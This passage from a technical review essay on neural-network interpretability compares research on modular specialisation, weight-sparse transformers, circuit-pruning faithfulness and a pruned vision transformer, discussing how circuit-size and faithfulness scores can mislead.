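This Q is a score, not the matrix above, and it runs from 0 when every connection between the modules exists to almost 0.5 when hardly any do. On two of the three measures, specialisation began to rise only when Q was above 0.49, which means that fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction existed. The third measure rose earlier but stayed low until Q reached about 0.4. At a Q of 0.35, there was little or no specialisation, even though more than 80% of the possible connections between modules were missing.

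They also had to deal with random networks scoring well on their measures. They had planned to retrain a module's readout to see which digit it could recognise, but this worked very well even when the module's recurrent weights were random, because its full state still contained so much of the image. They therefore passed the module's information through five neurons before the readout. Another of their measures searches for a useful subset of the weights. This search can also succeed in random networks, so they checked that it did substantially better in trained ones.

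*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) repeated the study with modules of 25 neurons and an ablation-based measure. Specialisation was still weak at a Q above 0.4. It increased when the modules were small or had few connections between them, and decreased when the two digits tended to be the same. When both modules saw both digits, module size mattered most, and the modules specialised once neither was large enough to recognise both digits on its own.

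Specialisation also changed over time. In networks with many connections between modules, it fell as soon as the modules began to communicate. A network can therefore be functionally modular at one step and not at the next, which a single score for the whole network would not show.

### Sparse weights and five arithmetic rules

In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained a network with three hidden layers to compute five results from two binary inputs: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). During training they penalised the absolute size of the weights, which pushes many of them to zero. They did not build modules into the network or change coordinates.

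They then removed each weight in turn and measured how much each rule's output changed. From these effects they computed a modularity score, M. If pᵣ is the share of a weight's total effect that falls on rule r, the weight scores

(Σ pᵣ² − 1/5) ÷ (1 − 1/5).

A weight scores 1 if it affects one rule, 0.375 if it affects two equally, and 0 if it affects all five equally. M is the average of these scores over the selected weights, with more influential weights counting for more. In the third block of hidden-layer weights, the median M was 0.277 without the penalty and 0.883 with a strong one. The first block stayed much less specialised, so the networks seem to share their early processing and separate the rules later.

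Sparsity could raise M without any meaningful division of labour. If a neuron in the last hidden layer has only one output weight left, its incoming weights can affect only one rule, so they all score 1. A comparison with shuffled weights, like the one Filan and colleagues used for clusterability, would show how much of M depends on where the remaining weights are.

Shi and colleagues also kept only the most influential weights for one rule, at most a quarter of each weight matrix, and removed the rest. The remaining subnetwork mostly preserved that rule, which is good evidence that these weights are sufficient for it. It did worse on the other rules, but this is partly a result of the procedure. Each rule has its own outputs, and the procedure removes every output weight that doesn't affect the chosen rule. The other outputs then receive nothing from the hidden layers, so they would fail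 however the hidden layers were organised.

The researchers also combined subnetworks without retraining them. They fed the addition subnetwork's output into the multiplication subnetwork to compute a(a + b), and computed the same rule as a² + ab. With strong penalties, both combinations did at least as well on that rule as the original network. This shows that the subnetworks can be reused. It doesn't show that reuse requires sparsity, because recombination also worked without the penalty, though with much larger subnetworks.

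### What "not modular" can mean

Someone who calls a network "not modular" may be describing its wiring, its neurons or its subspaces, and evidence about one isn't enough to judge the others. The two-module networks had obvious structural modules, but their functions were mixed. The tanh networks' functions could be separated, though not by choosing neurons. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that they measured only the two modules they built, so they could have missed specialised structures spread across both.

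Even among neurons, the modules found depend on what "function" means. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) grouped neurons either by how they responded to inputs or by how they affected outputs. Methods of the same kind usually agreed on the groups, but the two kinds hardly agreed. Retrieval and ablation may disagree for the same reason, since retrieval depends on how a layer responds to inputs and ablation depends on how the rest of the network uses that response.

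The relevant meaning of "module" depends on the purpose. Deleting a function by removing neurons requires modules made of neurons, but someone who can apply a matrix to the network's state while it runs can work with subspaces. Saha and colleagues point out that modules made of neurons also need less wiring, because later circuits need to connect only to the relevant neurons.

A negative result is most useful if it names the functions, the kind of coordinate change and the test. For example, another researcher can check the claim "We found no rotation that lets us both ablate motion while sparing colour and ablate colour while sparing motion", whereas "The tanh network has no modules" is too broad.

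## Language models trained with almost all weights at zero

Most language models are dense, meaning nearly all their weights are non-zero, and their circuits are often too large to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid this problem by training transformers with very few non-zero weights, about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest. They scored each model by how small a circuit it needs for a simple task.

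### How the weights become zero

The researchers train the models on Python code. After every training step, they keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they keep starts at 100% and falls to its target over the first half of training. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later step makes it large enough. They also keep only about a quarter of the activations at various points in the network. Zhang, by contrast, pruned a vision transformer after training.

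A neuron with so few connections can read from and write to only a few coordinates, or channels, of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many channels. The zeros also tie the computation to those particular channels. Rotating an ordinary transformer's residual stream and adjusting the weights to match doesn't change the model's output, but here it would make zero weights nonzero.

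Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to train frontier models this way. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. This trade-off improves as models get larger.

### Circuit size as a score

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which a model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to choose between ".add" and "+=" after a variable's name, depending on whether the variable was defined earlier as a set or a string.

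They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task. The nodes of a circuit are very small: a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention layer, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. Each node i gets a number τᵢ. If τᵢ is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise the researchers freeze it at its average activation over the training text. An optimiser adjusts these numbers to minimise

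task error + c × (number of nodes kept),

where c sets the price of a node. As with L0, an all-or-nothing choice gives no useful gradient, so the optimiser uses the gradient of a smooth curve in its place. The target error was usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The researchers also rescaled and shifted each circuit's final outputs to improve its calibration, and they say it is unclear whether this is principled.

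The score is the average number of edges in a circuit across the tasks, where an edge is a non-zero weight that joins two of the circuit's nodes. Circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with the same training loss. When the researchers ablated only a circuit's nodes, performance on the task collapsed, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

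Part of the sixteenfold difference could come from how edges are counted. In a dense model, ten nodes that each take input from the same ten others have 100 edges. If only one weight in ten is non-zero, they have about ten edges, whether or not people find them easier to understand.

Gao and colleagues describe circuit size as "only a proxy for interpretability", and one of their experiments supports this. They replaced each node's activation with one of two values, low or high. If the circuit still works, a reader needs to know only whether each node is on, not how strongly. The results were noisy, but models with fewer non-zero weights tended to do worse on this test, although their circuits were smaller. So more sparsity tended to improve one reasonable measure of how easy a circuit is to describe and worsen another.

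### Closing a string

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it uses attention. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value for each token. The head multiplies the current token's query by each earlier token's key to determine how much weight that earlier token gets, then outputs the weighted average of the values.

Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening quotation mark. The quote detector gives a positive signal for either kind of mark, and the quote classifier gives a positive signal for a double quote and a negative one for a single quote. A later attention head uses the detector's signal as its key and the classifier's signal as its value. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends mainly to the opening quote and copies the sign of the classifier's signal there. A positive result favours a double quote, and a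 negative result favours a single one.

Gao and colleagues are confident that this is how the model closes strings on their task. On the full range of training text, only some of the nodes respond solely to what their labels suggest. The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them.

### Counting brackets

In another task, the model must close a Python list with one bracket if the list is flat and two if it is nested. The circuit begins with channels that detect opening brackets. An attention head then gives every token about the same weight, so it outputs the average of the bracket signal over the text so far. A second head turns that average into a yes-or-no signal for whether the list is nested.

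Averaging is a poor way to count brackets because the result also depends on the length of the list. With a cut-off of 0.15, for example, the model would correctly classify a 10-token flat list with one opening bracket, which averages 0.1, and a 10-token nested list with two, which averages 0.2. But if the nested list grew to 40 tokens, its average would fall to 0.05, and the model would probably close it with one bracket instead of two.

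The full, unpruned model did fail on long nested lists, and its failures correlated with the strength of the averaged signal. The researchers also caused the opposite error, making the model treat a flat list as nested, by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. Long lists caused the same failure in dense models of similar ability, so the weakness isn't specific to sparse training.

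I think this result is stronger evidence than the edge count, because it is about how the whole model behaves on inputs that weren't used to find the circuit.

 

The example is also favourable. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits to interpret because the circuits looked simple, and they tidied this one by hand, removing redundant parts and rescaling two activations to compensate. The circuit for tracking a variable's type was only partly interpretable.

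### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Drori counted nodes instead of edges, so the extra edges in dense models can't fully explain the difference in size.

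The circuits also looked readable, but Drori found several ways in which they differed from the models they came from.

Drori tested the pruning method on a nonsensical task. In the ordinary task, the model should continue "when rita went to the woods," with "she" and the same sentence about Leo with "he". Drori changed the correct answers to "when" for female names and "is" for male ones. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The ordinary task needed about 10 nodes, so circuit size did distinguish the two tasks. But the full model presumably has no mechanism for the nonsensical task, so high accuracy in a small circuit doesn't show that the full model works that way.

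Another circuit left out an important step. In the full model, an attention head that helps choose the pronoun reads mostly from the name. The pruned circuit had no query or key nodes, so the head gave every token equal weight. The circuit still worked because its remaining value nodes were active almost only on names. A reader of this circuit would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need to find the name.

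Some nodes changed meaning between the pruned circuit and the full model. One was negative on female names in the circuit but positive on male names in the full model. Another separated questions from statements in the circuit, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence didn't indicate which kind it was. Labels based on these nodes' activations in the circuit would therefore be wrong for the full model.

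The last experiment tested the circuits on new inputs. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the next word should be "him", to match Leo. Drori pruned using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. On those sentences, a circuit gets the same answer whether it matches the first person's gender or chooses the opposite of the second person's. The two rules give different answers when both people have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on such sentences, so it must have been using something like the first rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target error. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences, which means they used the wrong rule.

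The two readings of the XOR network raised the same difficulty, since they agreed on every ordinary input but disagreed elsewhere. The bracket circuit passed such a test, but many of Drori's circuits failed one.

### How pruning can cheat

Drori suspected that the final normalisation step was part of the problem. This step rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the model chooses a token. Suppose the full model's stream has size 100, with a component of 10 towards the right answer. Rescaling the stream to size 1 reduces that component to 0.1. If pruning shrinks the stream to size 10, a component of only 1 towards the right answer also becomes 0.1. The pruned circuit then looks as strong as the full model, even though it lacks most of the nodes that contributed to the right answer.

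When Drori fixed the rescaling at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. They did better on same-gender sentences in one sparse model but worse in a smaller one. Drori used the same pruning settings for all 100 runs on each model, so an unlucky choice of settings might explain the difference.

A commenter on the post described a more general way to cheat, having seen something similar when pruning circuits made from decomposed weights. Suppose pruning keeps one node that adds 1 to the right answer and deletes two others that add 4 and −4. Deleting both leaves the total at 1, so they look irrelevant, but deleting only the node that adds 4 would change the total to −3. The commenter suggested letting an adversary choose which of the supposedly irrelevant nodes to ablate to maximize the error. The adversary would have to make one choice for a whole batch of inputs, because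 otherwise it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise.

Freezing nodes at their averages may make circuits look better than they are, because an optimiser that tries many combinations of nodes will select for the rare ones that help. Gao and colleagues had argued that this was unlikely, since unusual activations should harm a model much more often than they help it. Their argument is reasonable for nodes deleted at random rather than chosen by an optimiser.

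Drori also cites earlier studies in which researchers got networks with random weights to perform well on vision tasks only by choosing which parts to mask. One commenter objected that if you search enough random pieces of metal, you will eventually find a usable screw, but a screw's shape may still tell you something about its purpose. That seems right, but it also means that finding a screw this way is weak evidence that anyone made it.

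Drori acknowledges that none of this counts against sparse training itself. Unlike the original study, Drori's experiments set deleted nodes to zero, because this usually gave smaller circuits than freezing them at their averages. Another commenter, who had generally found the opposite, was surprised but called the evidence that nodes change their behaviour "very crisp". Drori later thought that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, although those circuits would have needed about 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name.

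### What replaces a deleted node

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, had already shown how much such choices affect a circuit's measured faithfulness. They list six choices researchers make in testing a circuit, including whether to ablate nodes or edges, what to replace the deleted activations with, and whether to treat all token positions alike.

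Their main example is a well-known circuit in GPT-2 that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". They measured how far the model prefers the right name to the wrong one, using its raw scores for the two names:

recovery = (circuit's preference ÷ full model's preference) × 100%.

The circuit's discoverers reported a score of 87%. Miller and colleagues used other reasonable methods and got scores above 100% and below 0%. When they ablated edges at specific token positions, the method that best matches what the discoverers proposed, the median score was well above 100%.

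The percentage also depends on when the averaging is done. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on both. Averaging the preferences first gives 2 ÷ 2.5, or 80%. Computing a percentage for each sentence first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. In the experiments, the circuit matched the model well on average but poorly on many individual sentences.

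Sometimes there is more than one correct way to replace a connection's signal when testing whether it belongs in a circuit. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program rather than trained. One of its connections carries only the position of each token. Replacing that signal with zeros destroys the information, so the connection has to be in the circuit. Replacing it with the signal from another input changes nothing, because positions are the same in every input, so the connection can be left out. Either circuit is correct, depending on whether we want to explain how the model works out where each token is or take that as given.

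A commenter on the forum version of *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* pointed out that "mean ablation" is ambiguous because it depends on which text supplies the average. Gao and colleagues averaged over all their training text. This is more demanding than averaging over the task's own sentences, because it also removes information that stays the same throughout the task. They rejected swapping activations between paired prompts because it missed part of the computation. In their task about sets and strings, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so the swap leaves the name in place and the circuit doesn't need to copy it.

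The researchers also acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing. To pass, the model must still perform well when researchers replace an irrelevant node's activation with its value from any other input, or swap any two activations that supposedly mean the same thing.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing each deleted component with the constant that keeps the error lowest, and reports that this gives smaller circuits with lower error. Given Drori's experience, that result alone is a weak reason to prefer a method. The choice of constant doesn't change the network, so the change in circuit size comes from the test.

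### Describing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights rather than circuits and asked when a single weight matters. They used OpenAI's sparse Python model, one sparse and one dense model from Drori's work, and the dense Pythia 70M.

They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote 100 candidate rules, each a short Python function that is true or false at every token. One rule, for example, was that the token is "import" or "from". To score a rule, they kept the weight only where the rule was true and measured

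recovery = 1 − (error with the rule − normal error) ÷ (error without the weight − normal error).

They then kept the weight only where the rule was false and called the result the inverse. The rule's score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75.

Suppose removing a weight raises the error from 2.000 to 2.010. Keeping it only where the rule is true gives an error of 2.002, so recovery is 0.8. Keeping it only where the rule is false gives 2.008, so the inverse is 0.2. The score is 0.8, and the weight passes. A rule that is always true would have perfect recovery, so the researchers rejected any rule that was true at more than half of all positions, which limits a random rule's score to about 0.5.

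They chose the best rule on one sample of text and tested it on other samples. The robust rate counts only weights whose average score over ten new samples was at least 0.75 and reliably above the score an uninterpretable weight would get.

| Model | Original text | One new sample | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
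| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

All these rates leave out weights that are exactly zero. The conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the test on one new sample. The stricter test lowers every rate but makes the contrast between sparse and dense models much larger. Stable differences between weights accounted for about 85–90% of the variation in scores in the sparse models but only 47% in Pythia, so much of what looked interpretable in Pythia depended on which text the researchers happened to use.

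Weights with large effects were the most likely to be interpretable. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights that changed the average error by at least 0.0001 were robustly interpretable. Morcos and colleagues found no such link between importance and class selectivity in image networks. Some of the link in the language models may come from measurement, because the score involves dividing by the change in error and is unreliable when that change is tiny. The dense models had very few weights with large effects, and the sample from Pythia had none, so there is little basis for comparing sparse and dense models on the weights that matter most.

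This score is closer to the network's computation than an auto-interpretability score, since a rule passes only if it identifies where the weight affects the output. But it still depends on the reader. Switching language models changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the four networks stayed in the same order. The same weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when rules could use only the current token and 0.83 when they could also use the previous eight, because whether a token opens or closes a string depends on what came before it.

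A neuron's label can also hide what its weights do. One neuron in the Python model seems to simply detect numbers, but its nine input weights have different roles, such as responding to one-digit, two-digit or three-digit numbers. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim stress that their rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes.

### A transformer with few active neurons

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) makes activations sparse instead of weights. Its main model has five layers and was trained on short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active on each token can contribute to the output.

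On a detection test of 100 of these neurons, the sparse model had an average auto-interpretability score of 0.866, where guessing would give 0.5. A dense model with the same prediction error scored 0.605. A dense model with as many neurons as the sparse one scored 0.667, so the extra neurons account for only a small part of the gain.

The researchers use this score to support treating the neurons as known, meaningful units for testing other interpretability methods. But one legibility score can't validate another unless independent evidence connects at least one of them to the network's computation. Heap and colleagues found that high auto-interpretability scores are possible without any learning, and Korznikov and colleagues don't report the score of an untrained version of their sparse model. Two scores can also rise together because sparsity improves both. Drori's circuits were small and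 readable, but some used the wrong rule.

Ablation provides some of the missing evidence. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the researchers found 11 neurons that reproduced 96% of the model's probability for "eat" with all other neurons set to zero. Ablating those 11 left 20% of the probability, while ablating 11 random neurons left almost all of it. Across 16 prompts, the median circuit needed 12 neurons to reproduce at least 95% of the probability.

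Other circuits were sufficient but far from necessary. Three neurons reproduced 96% of the probability of "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the", but ablating them left about 90% of it, so the model had other ways to predict the word. Each circuit also explains only one prompt, which is much easier than explaining a whole task.

The neurons are also useful for testing other methods, whether or not anyone can describe them. Korznikov and colleagues read each neuron's output vector directly from the weights and checked whether a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder recovered it, giving both the right number of latents and the right level of sparsity. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's output vector and the closest latent was 0.465 for the autoencoder and 0.709 for the transcoder. The autoencoder did poorly even though the layer's output was a sparse sum of the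 kind the method is based on.

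## A pruned vision transformer scored at five levels

Training a sparse transformer from scratch takes far more computation than training a dense one, but deleting weights from a finished network takes little. Zhang tested whether pruning a vision transformer this way makes it easier to interpret, scoring it at five levels: the weights, individual neurons, the features of a sparse autoencoder, circuits for single classes of image, and attribution maps, which rank pixels by how much they mattered to a prediction.

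### The models and their control

The main model, DeiT-III, is a 12-block transformer that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Zhang repeated many of the tests on a related model, DeiT-B.

The pruning method, Wanda, scores the weight from input j to output i as |Wᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖, where ‖Xⱼ‖ is the overall size of input j's activations on sample images. It then deletes the lowest-scoring weights into each output. For example, a weight of 0.1 on an input of size 50 scores 5, and a weight of 1 on an input of size 2 scores 2, so Wanda would delete the larger weight first.

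Zhang deleted 70% or 90% of the weights and trained the remaining ones for two more passes through the ImageNet training images. Some models were trained on the image labels (finetuning) and others to match the dense model's predictions (distillation). The control for finetuning is a dense model given the same extra training. Distillation needs no separate control, because the dense model already matches its own predictions.

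| Score | Dense | Dense, finetuned | 70% pruned, finetuned | 90% pruned, finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.7% | 81.6% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| Modularity gap | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Neuron discriminability | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
| Variance explained by the SAE | 99.3% | 96.1% | 94.1% | not reported |
| Insertion score | 0.599 | 0.708 | 0.662 | 0.354 |
| Insertion score ÷ confidence | 0.770 | 0.790 | 0.766 | 0.577 |

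Finetuning alone cost 2.1 points of accuracy, and deleting 70% of the weights cost only another 1.2.

### Cleaner clusters in the weights

The modularity gap is how far a network's n-cut lies below the average n-cut of 20 shuffled copies, so a larger gap means cleaner clusters. Zhang computed it for the MLP layer in each block and averaged the results. Finetuning did not change the average gap, but 70% pruning doubled it and 90% pruning nearly quadrupled it.

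Much of this increase comes from the positions of the zeros. When Zhang left the zeros in place and shuffled only the surviving weights, the gap was 0.33 at 70% and 0.48 at 90%. Pruning also raised the share of tiny clusters, those with under 1% of a block's nodes, from 20% in the dense model to about 40% in the pruned ones. Every cluster counts equally in the n-cut, so nearly disconnected fragments could account for some of the improvement, although they never held more than 1.5% of the nodes.

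### Changes due to finetuning

For each class, Zhang took the 50 neurons in the last block with the largest estimated effect on that class's score. A neuron's discriminability is the larger of A and 1 − A, where A is the AUROC for recognising the class from the neuron's activation. A neuron that is reliably less active on the class therefore scores as well as one that is reliably more active.

Finetuning explains the fall in discriminability from 0.853 in the dense model to 0.791 in the 70% pruned model. In the control, which was finetuned but not pruned, discriminability fell further, to 0.773, so pruning raised it slightly. Pruning lowered it in DeiT-B, but finetuning had the larger effect in both models.

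The SAE results have the same problem. Finetuning caused most of the loss in reconstruction, and it made DeiT-III's SAE features less discriminating by about as much as pruning did. The SAE features are also weak evidence about the network, because at least 68% of the latents in each SAE were never active and the SAEs fitted the pruned models less well.

To compute the insertion score, Zhang started from a blank image and added pixels in the order that the attribution map ranked them. The score is the average probability of the predicted class as pixels are added. It was higher in the 70% pruned model than in the original, but higher still in the finetuned control. Finetuning had raised the model's average confidence from 0.78 to 0.89, and the differences nearly disappear when the scores are divided by confidence.

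The deletion score measures how quickly the model's confidence falls as pixels are removed in the same order, and a lower score is supposed to mean a better map. It fell from 0.216 in the dense model to 0.180 in the 70% pruned model, but the score for random maps also fell, from 0.394 to 0.317. The pruned model's confidence fell faster whichever pixels were removed, so its lower score partly reflects a more fragile network.

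Finetuning at a tenth of the learning rate still moved most of the neuron and attribution scores at least as much as pruning did.

### Making circuits comparable

Zhang extracted a circuit for each of 100 classes in DeiT-III and 20 in DeiT-B. An optimiser selected which nodes to keep and replaced the others with their average activations, as in Gao and colleagues' work on sparse language models. DeiT-III has 74,160 nodes, including neurons, the queries, keys and values of attention heads, and the channels through which layers read and write. Each circuit was only required to distinguish images in its class from all others.

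Three choices kept the comparison between dense and pruned models from depending too much on the search.

The first was to train circuits to match the model's own decisions instead of the correct labels. A circuit trained on labels can learn a rule that the model doesn't use. Zhang searched for circuits that gave one class's score to images of an unrelated class, and found some that were 92.9% accurate on new images, using 19% of the dense model's nodes. Drori had found the same weakness with nonsensical pronouns. Some label-trained circuits in the 90% pruned model recognised their class better than the whole model did.

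The second choice concerned LayerNorm, which divides the activations by their standard deviation, s. Pruning usually shrinks s, so this step can amplify the few nodes that remain in a circuit. Drori's remedy was to fix s at the full model's value. This was unstable in Zhang's experiments because ablation sometimes made the activations much larger, and nine circuits ended up with no nodes. Zhang's "clamp" divides by the full model's s or the current s, whichever is larger. If the full model's s is 10, the clamp still divides by 10 when ablation reduces s to 2, but divides by 50 when ablation raises s to 50.

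The third choice was to compare circuits that matched their models equally well. Raw agreement is misleading here because a model that rarely recognises a class is easy to agree with. Zhang used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Suppose a circuit and its model agree on 84% of images. If each answers "yes" half the time, κ is 0.68, because they would agree on 50% of images by chance. If each answers "yes" on only 20% of images, κ falls to 0.50, because chance agreement rises to 68%. For each class, Zhang found the lowest κ among the models' circuits, then trimmed every circuit to the smallest size that still reached that κ. Matching raw agreement instead would have made the distilled 90% model's circuits look smaller than the dense model's.

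### Fewer weights but slightly more nodes

The dense model's circuits contained 15.0% of its nodes on average, or about 11,100. The pruned models' circuits were larger by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points, or 420 to 620 nodes. Finetuning explains only part of this increase. When the comparison included a finetuned dense model as a control, circuits in the 70% pruned model were still 0.58 percentage points larger than the control's.

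The same circuits had about 3 times fewer weights at 70% sparsity and 9 times fewer at 90%. But deleting the same percentages of a circuit's weights at random would leave it with 3.3 and 10 times fewer. The dense model's circuits held 22.8% of its weights, and the pruned models' circuits held a share of the surviving weights that was 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points higher. So pruning shrank the circuits slightly less than we would expect from random deletion.

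Pruning made the clusters cleaner and raised the structural score a great deal, but it did not separate the classes more cleanly. Circuits for related classes, such as two mammals, shared slightly more nodes than circuits for unrelated ones. This difference is a rough measure of functional organisation, and pruning hardly changed it.

The extra nodes don't necessarily mean the pruned models perform more complicated computations. An earlier version of the study, which had no finetuned control and did not match fidelity, reported a much larger difference. Its circuits contained 29.0% of nodes in the dense model and 41.6% in the 70% pruned one, which it attributed to pruning spreading the computation over more units. More than half of that difference already appeared in a model with only 10% of its weights removed, which suggests much of it came from retraining or from the way the circuits were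 extracted.

Zhang later tested the explanation with simple classifiers that use only a few neurons. In the early blocks, classifiers using eight neurons identified a class about as well in the 70% pruned model (an AUROC of 0.880) as in the finetuned dense model (0.884). Results in the late blocks were also unchanged. But at 90% sparsity, the early blocks lost some information.

The pruned models' circuits may also be larger because these models are more fragile. Replacing random nodes with their averages hurts them more than the dense model, so their circuits may need extra nodes just to withstand the ablation. Zhang checked this on 20 classes by giving deleted nodes their activations from an image of another class instead. The 90% model's circuits were then only 0.18 points larger than the dense model's, compared with 1.46 when using averages. The 70% model's circuits were still 1.09 points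 larger, so fragility to averages doesn't fully explain the difference in size.

The comparison also depends on the clamp. On another 20-class test, circuits were matched on raw agreement. With the clamp, the distilled models' circuits were 0.77 and 0.29 points larger than the dense model's. Without it, they were 0.18 and 2.32 points smaller, though neither of those differences was statistically distinguishable from zero. Removing the clamp damaged the dense model's circuits more than the 90% model's, so the dense model needed larger circuits to reach the same agreement.

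That test reused circuits learned with the clamp, so a new search without it might produce a different result. In circuits that Zhang had trained on labels without the clamp, fixing LayerNorm lowered accuracy by 22.6 points for the dense model and 11.3 points for the 90% model. The dense model's circuits had evidently gained more from amplification, which would make them look smaller in a new search.

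The order of the training images also affected the result. The distilled 90% model's circuits were 6.1 points larger than the dense model's when all the images of a class were shown before the others, and 1.46 points larger when the images were shuffled. The study is good evidence that pruning did not substantially reduce the number of nodes needed for a class, but weaker evidence that pruning increased it.

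### Putting the deleted weights back

A circuit's size is informative only if the circuit contains something the network uses. To test whether the circuits did, Zhang pruned the dense DeiT-III to 70% without retraining it, which left an average accuracy of 70% on the 100 classes. For each class, Zhang then restored about three-quarters of the deleted weights that connected nodes in that class's dense circuit. These were only 3.6% of the weights in the model's blocks, but restoring them raised average accuracy to 84%.

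The control restored the same number of weights from outside the circuit, in the same layers and with similar pruning scores. In this comparison, restoring the circuit undid 94% of the damage and restoring the control weights undid 8%. The circuit did better in all 100 classes. Restoring weights chosen by a Wanda score computed on each class's images undid 65%, so the circuits also included weights that this simpler method missed.

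This is strong evidence about the network, because Zhang found the circuits using training images and measured the repair on different ones. It shows that a class depends on its circuit much more than on similar weights elsewhere, but not that the circuit is unique. Two searches with the images in the same order found circuits of similar size that shared only 65% of their combined nodes. Zhang therefore compares the circuits' sizes, not their particular nodes.

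Classes with larger circuits in the dense model tended to lose more accuracy when Zhang pruned the model to 90% and finetuned it, with a correlation of 0.44. Adding circuit size to the factors already known to predict this loss clearly improved predictions for new classes when the pruning method removed the smallest weights, but did not clearly improve them with Wanda.

### Why models trained to be sparse gave different results

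*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, lists the benefits of weight-sparse training as smaller circuits and neurons with more specific meanings. Zhang found that circuits had fewer weights but not fewer nodes, and that neurons were not consistently more specific.

Researchers disagree partly because they count different things. Gao and colleagues counted edges, and Zhang's circuits also shrank when measured that way. But Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits in sparse language models on two of three tasks, so there must be other reasons for the disagreement.

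One reason is probably how the models became sparse. Gao and colleagues imposed sparsity during training, so the model could learn to compute with few non-zero weights. They could also widen the model without adding non-zero weights, which gave it more neurons to divide concepts among. Zhang's models were much less sparse, had no extra neurons, and had only two passes through the data to adapt.

Adding sparsity after ordinary training can still simplify a model. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 and OLMo-7B further with a penalty on the number of links between tokens in their attention layers. They strengthened the penalty as long as prediction error stayed near a target. The finished models used less than 0.5% of their possible links. Their circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer attention heads and 5.4 to 97 times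 fewer links.

On one copying task, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads and the original needed 61. This reduction is the more interesting result because the penalty removed links but left every head in the model. However, Draye and colleagues compared their models with the originals, not with models given the same extra training without the penalty. They also made attention sparse rather than weights, so their success doesn't show that longer retraining would have changed Zhang's result.

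Researchers can get smaller circuits by describing a trained model in different units. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximated a weight matrix W as a product AB of two sparse matrices. Each new unit connects to a few inputs through A and a few outputs through B. They compared replacements with nearly equal prediction error, and their circuits needed fewer connections than those built from transcoders. Two exact factorisations with dense matrices needed more connections, so the saving came from sparsity and not from the new units alone. Zhang's study kept the model's original nodes, so it could not have found a simpler description of this kind.

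Architecture may matter as well. *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (2025) reports that as pruning reduced accuracy, attribution scores stayed stable or rose in convolutional networks, while most fell in vision transformers.

The tasks also differ greatly in difficulty. The language model's circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes, while a typical class circuit in DeiT-III has about 11,100. Recognising a zebra in a photograph probably requires much of the model's general image processing, which pruning may not be able to remove. None of these studies varied the timing, the amount of sparsity, the architecture and the task separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

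Zhang's own evidence comes from two similar vision transformers, both trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. DeiT-B had circuits for only 20 classes, and Zhang chose all the classes by hand. The matched circuits had an average κ of 0.69, so they reproduced the model's decisions imperfectly. The 90% pruned model also lost so much accuracy that some of its changes may come from poor performance more than from sparsity.

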